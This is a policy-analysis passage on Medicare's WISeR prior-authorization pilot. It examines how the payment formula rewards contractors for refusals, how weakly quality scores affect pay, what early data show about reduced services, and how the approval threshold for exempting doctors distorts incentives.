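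CMS says the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care, spending and doctors' administrative work, and to speed up decisions. In its request for applications, CMS planned to measure the quality of the review process, the experience of doctors and patients, and clinical outcomes, as well as spending. Surveys would cover whether requests were easy to submit, whether the requirements and reasons were clear, and whether answers came in time. Some results would count towards the companies' quality scores. For clinical outcomes, CMS proposed to watch for signs that patients who were refused treatment still had the problem, such as more surgery or more prescriptions for pain medication.

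The payment rules give these measures very different weights. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for each refusal of an advance request that qualifies for payment:

payment = average cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare's existing checks would have made anyway. The quality multiplier depends on the share of available quality points that the company earns:

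| Quality score | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% |
| 60–84% | 95% |
| Below 60% | 90% |

If a treatment costs Medicare $4,000 and the discount is 3%, a company with an excellent score earns $970 for refusing it, and a company with a score of zero earns $873. Either company earns nothing for approving it. Quality can change the payment by at most 10%, so a company that fell from the top band to the bottom could make up the loss with about 11% more paid refusals. The bands also give a company no financial reason to improve from 60% to 84%.

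In practice, this is a weighted index, with savings by far the largest component. The quality score covers less than CMS first proposed. In the payment methodology, CMS says the adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness, and that it may base payments on additional measures in future. Patients' experience was part of the plan for the score, but CMS doesn't list it there as affecting pay. CMS could still be collecting it, since records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, include survey answers from doctors and other providers about one of the companies.

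The programme has other safeguards besides the multiplier. A company gets no payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and it has to return the payment if an appeal succeeds. It bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and receives at most one payment however often it refuses the same request in that period. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

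These rules penalise wrong refusals mainly when someone challenges them. If doctors and patients overturn 40% of a company's wrong refusals, the company keeps an average of $582 (60% of $970) per wrong refusal, before costs and any penalty from an audit. If a patient gives up, the refused care counts as a saving. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the programme, reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

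The early record gives reason for concern, although an incentive doesn't prove that companies acted on it. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that within three months of the launch, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters also show that CMS was monitoring more than the measures in its payment formula.

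HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in service use in the programme's six states with the change elsewhere. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, use of services that didn't need approval did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the fall.

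The programme is working if most of the treatments that disappeared were useless, but it is harming patients if most were necessary. Neprash says we can't yet tell from the study which is true. A count of treatments has the same weakness as the agency's count of refusals, because it changes by the same amount whether the decision was right or wrong.

A company's response time can also understate how long a patient waits. CMS expects an answer within three days of each request or resubmission. A company can meet that standard every time while a patient waits weeks for his doctor to gather more documents. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned on his first trip that he needed approval. Those hours wouldn't appear in a company's response time.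 The director of the CMS centre that runs the programme says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. To test this, CMS would have to measure the patient's wait from the first request to the treatment.

WISeR uses a minimum threshold too. Doctors can skip the reviews if they have made at least ten requests and companies approve at least 90% of them. Because ten is a very small sample, a doctor whose requests each have an 85% chance of approval will get at least nine out of ten approved 54% of the time, while one with a 95% chance will miss the threshold about 9% of the time. In early data from Texas, companies approved only 62% of requests at first, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The company reviewing a doctor's requests also can't earn anything from refusing them once the doctor is exempt, so it has a financial reason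 to keep the doctor's approval rate below 90%.

CMS could learn much more by rechecking a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. It could also pay companies a flat fee for each request they review and set minimum standards for accuracy and patients' experience. A flat fee would give companies less reason to look for waste, so Medicare might save less, but companies would no longer earn more by refusing patients who needed the treatment.
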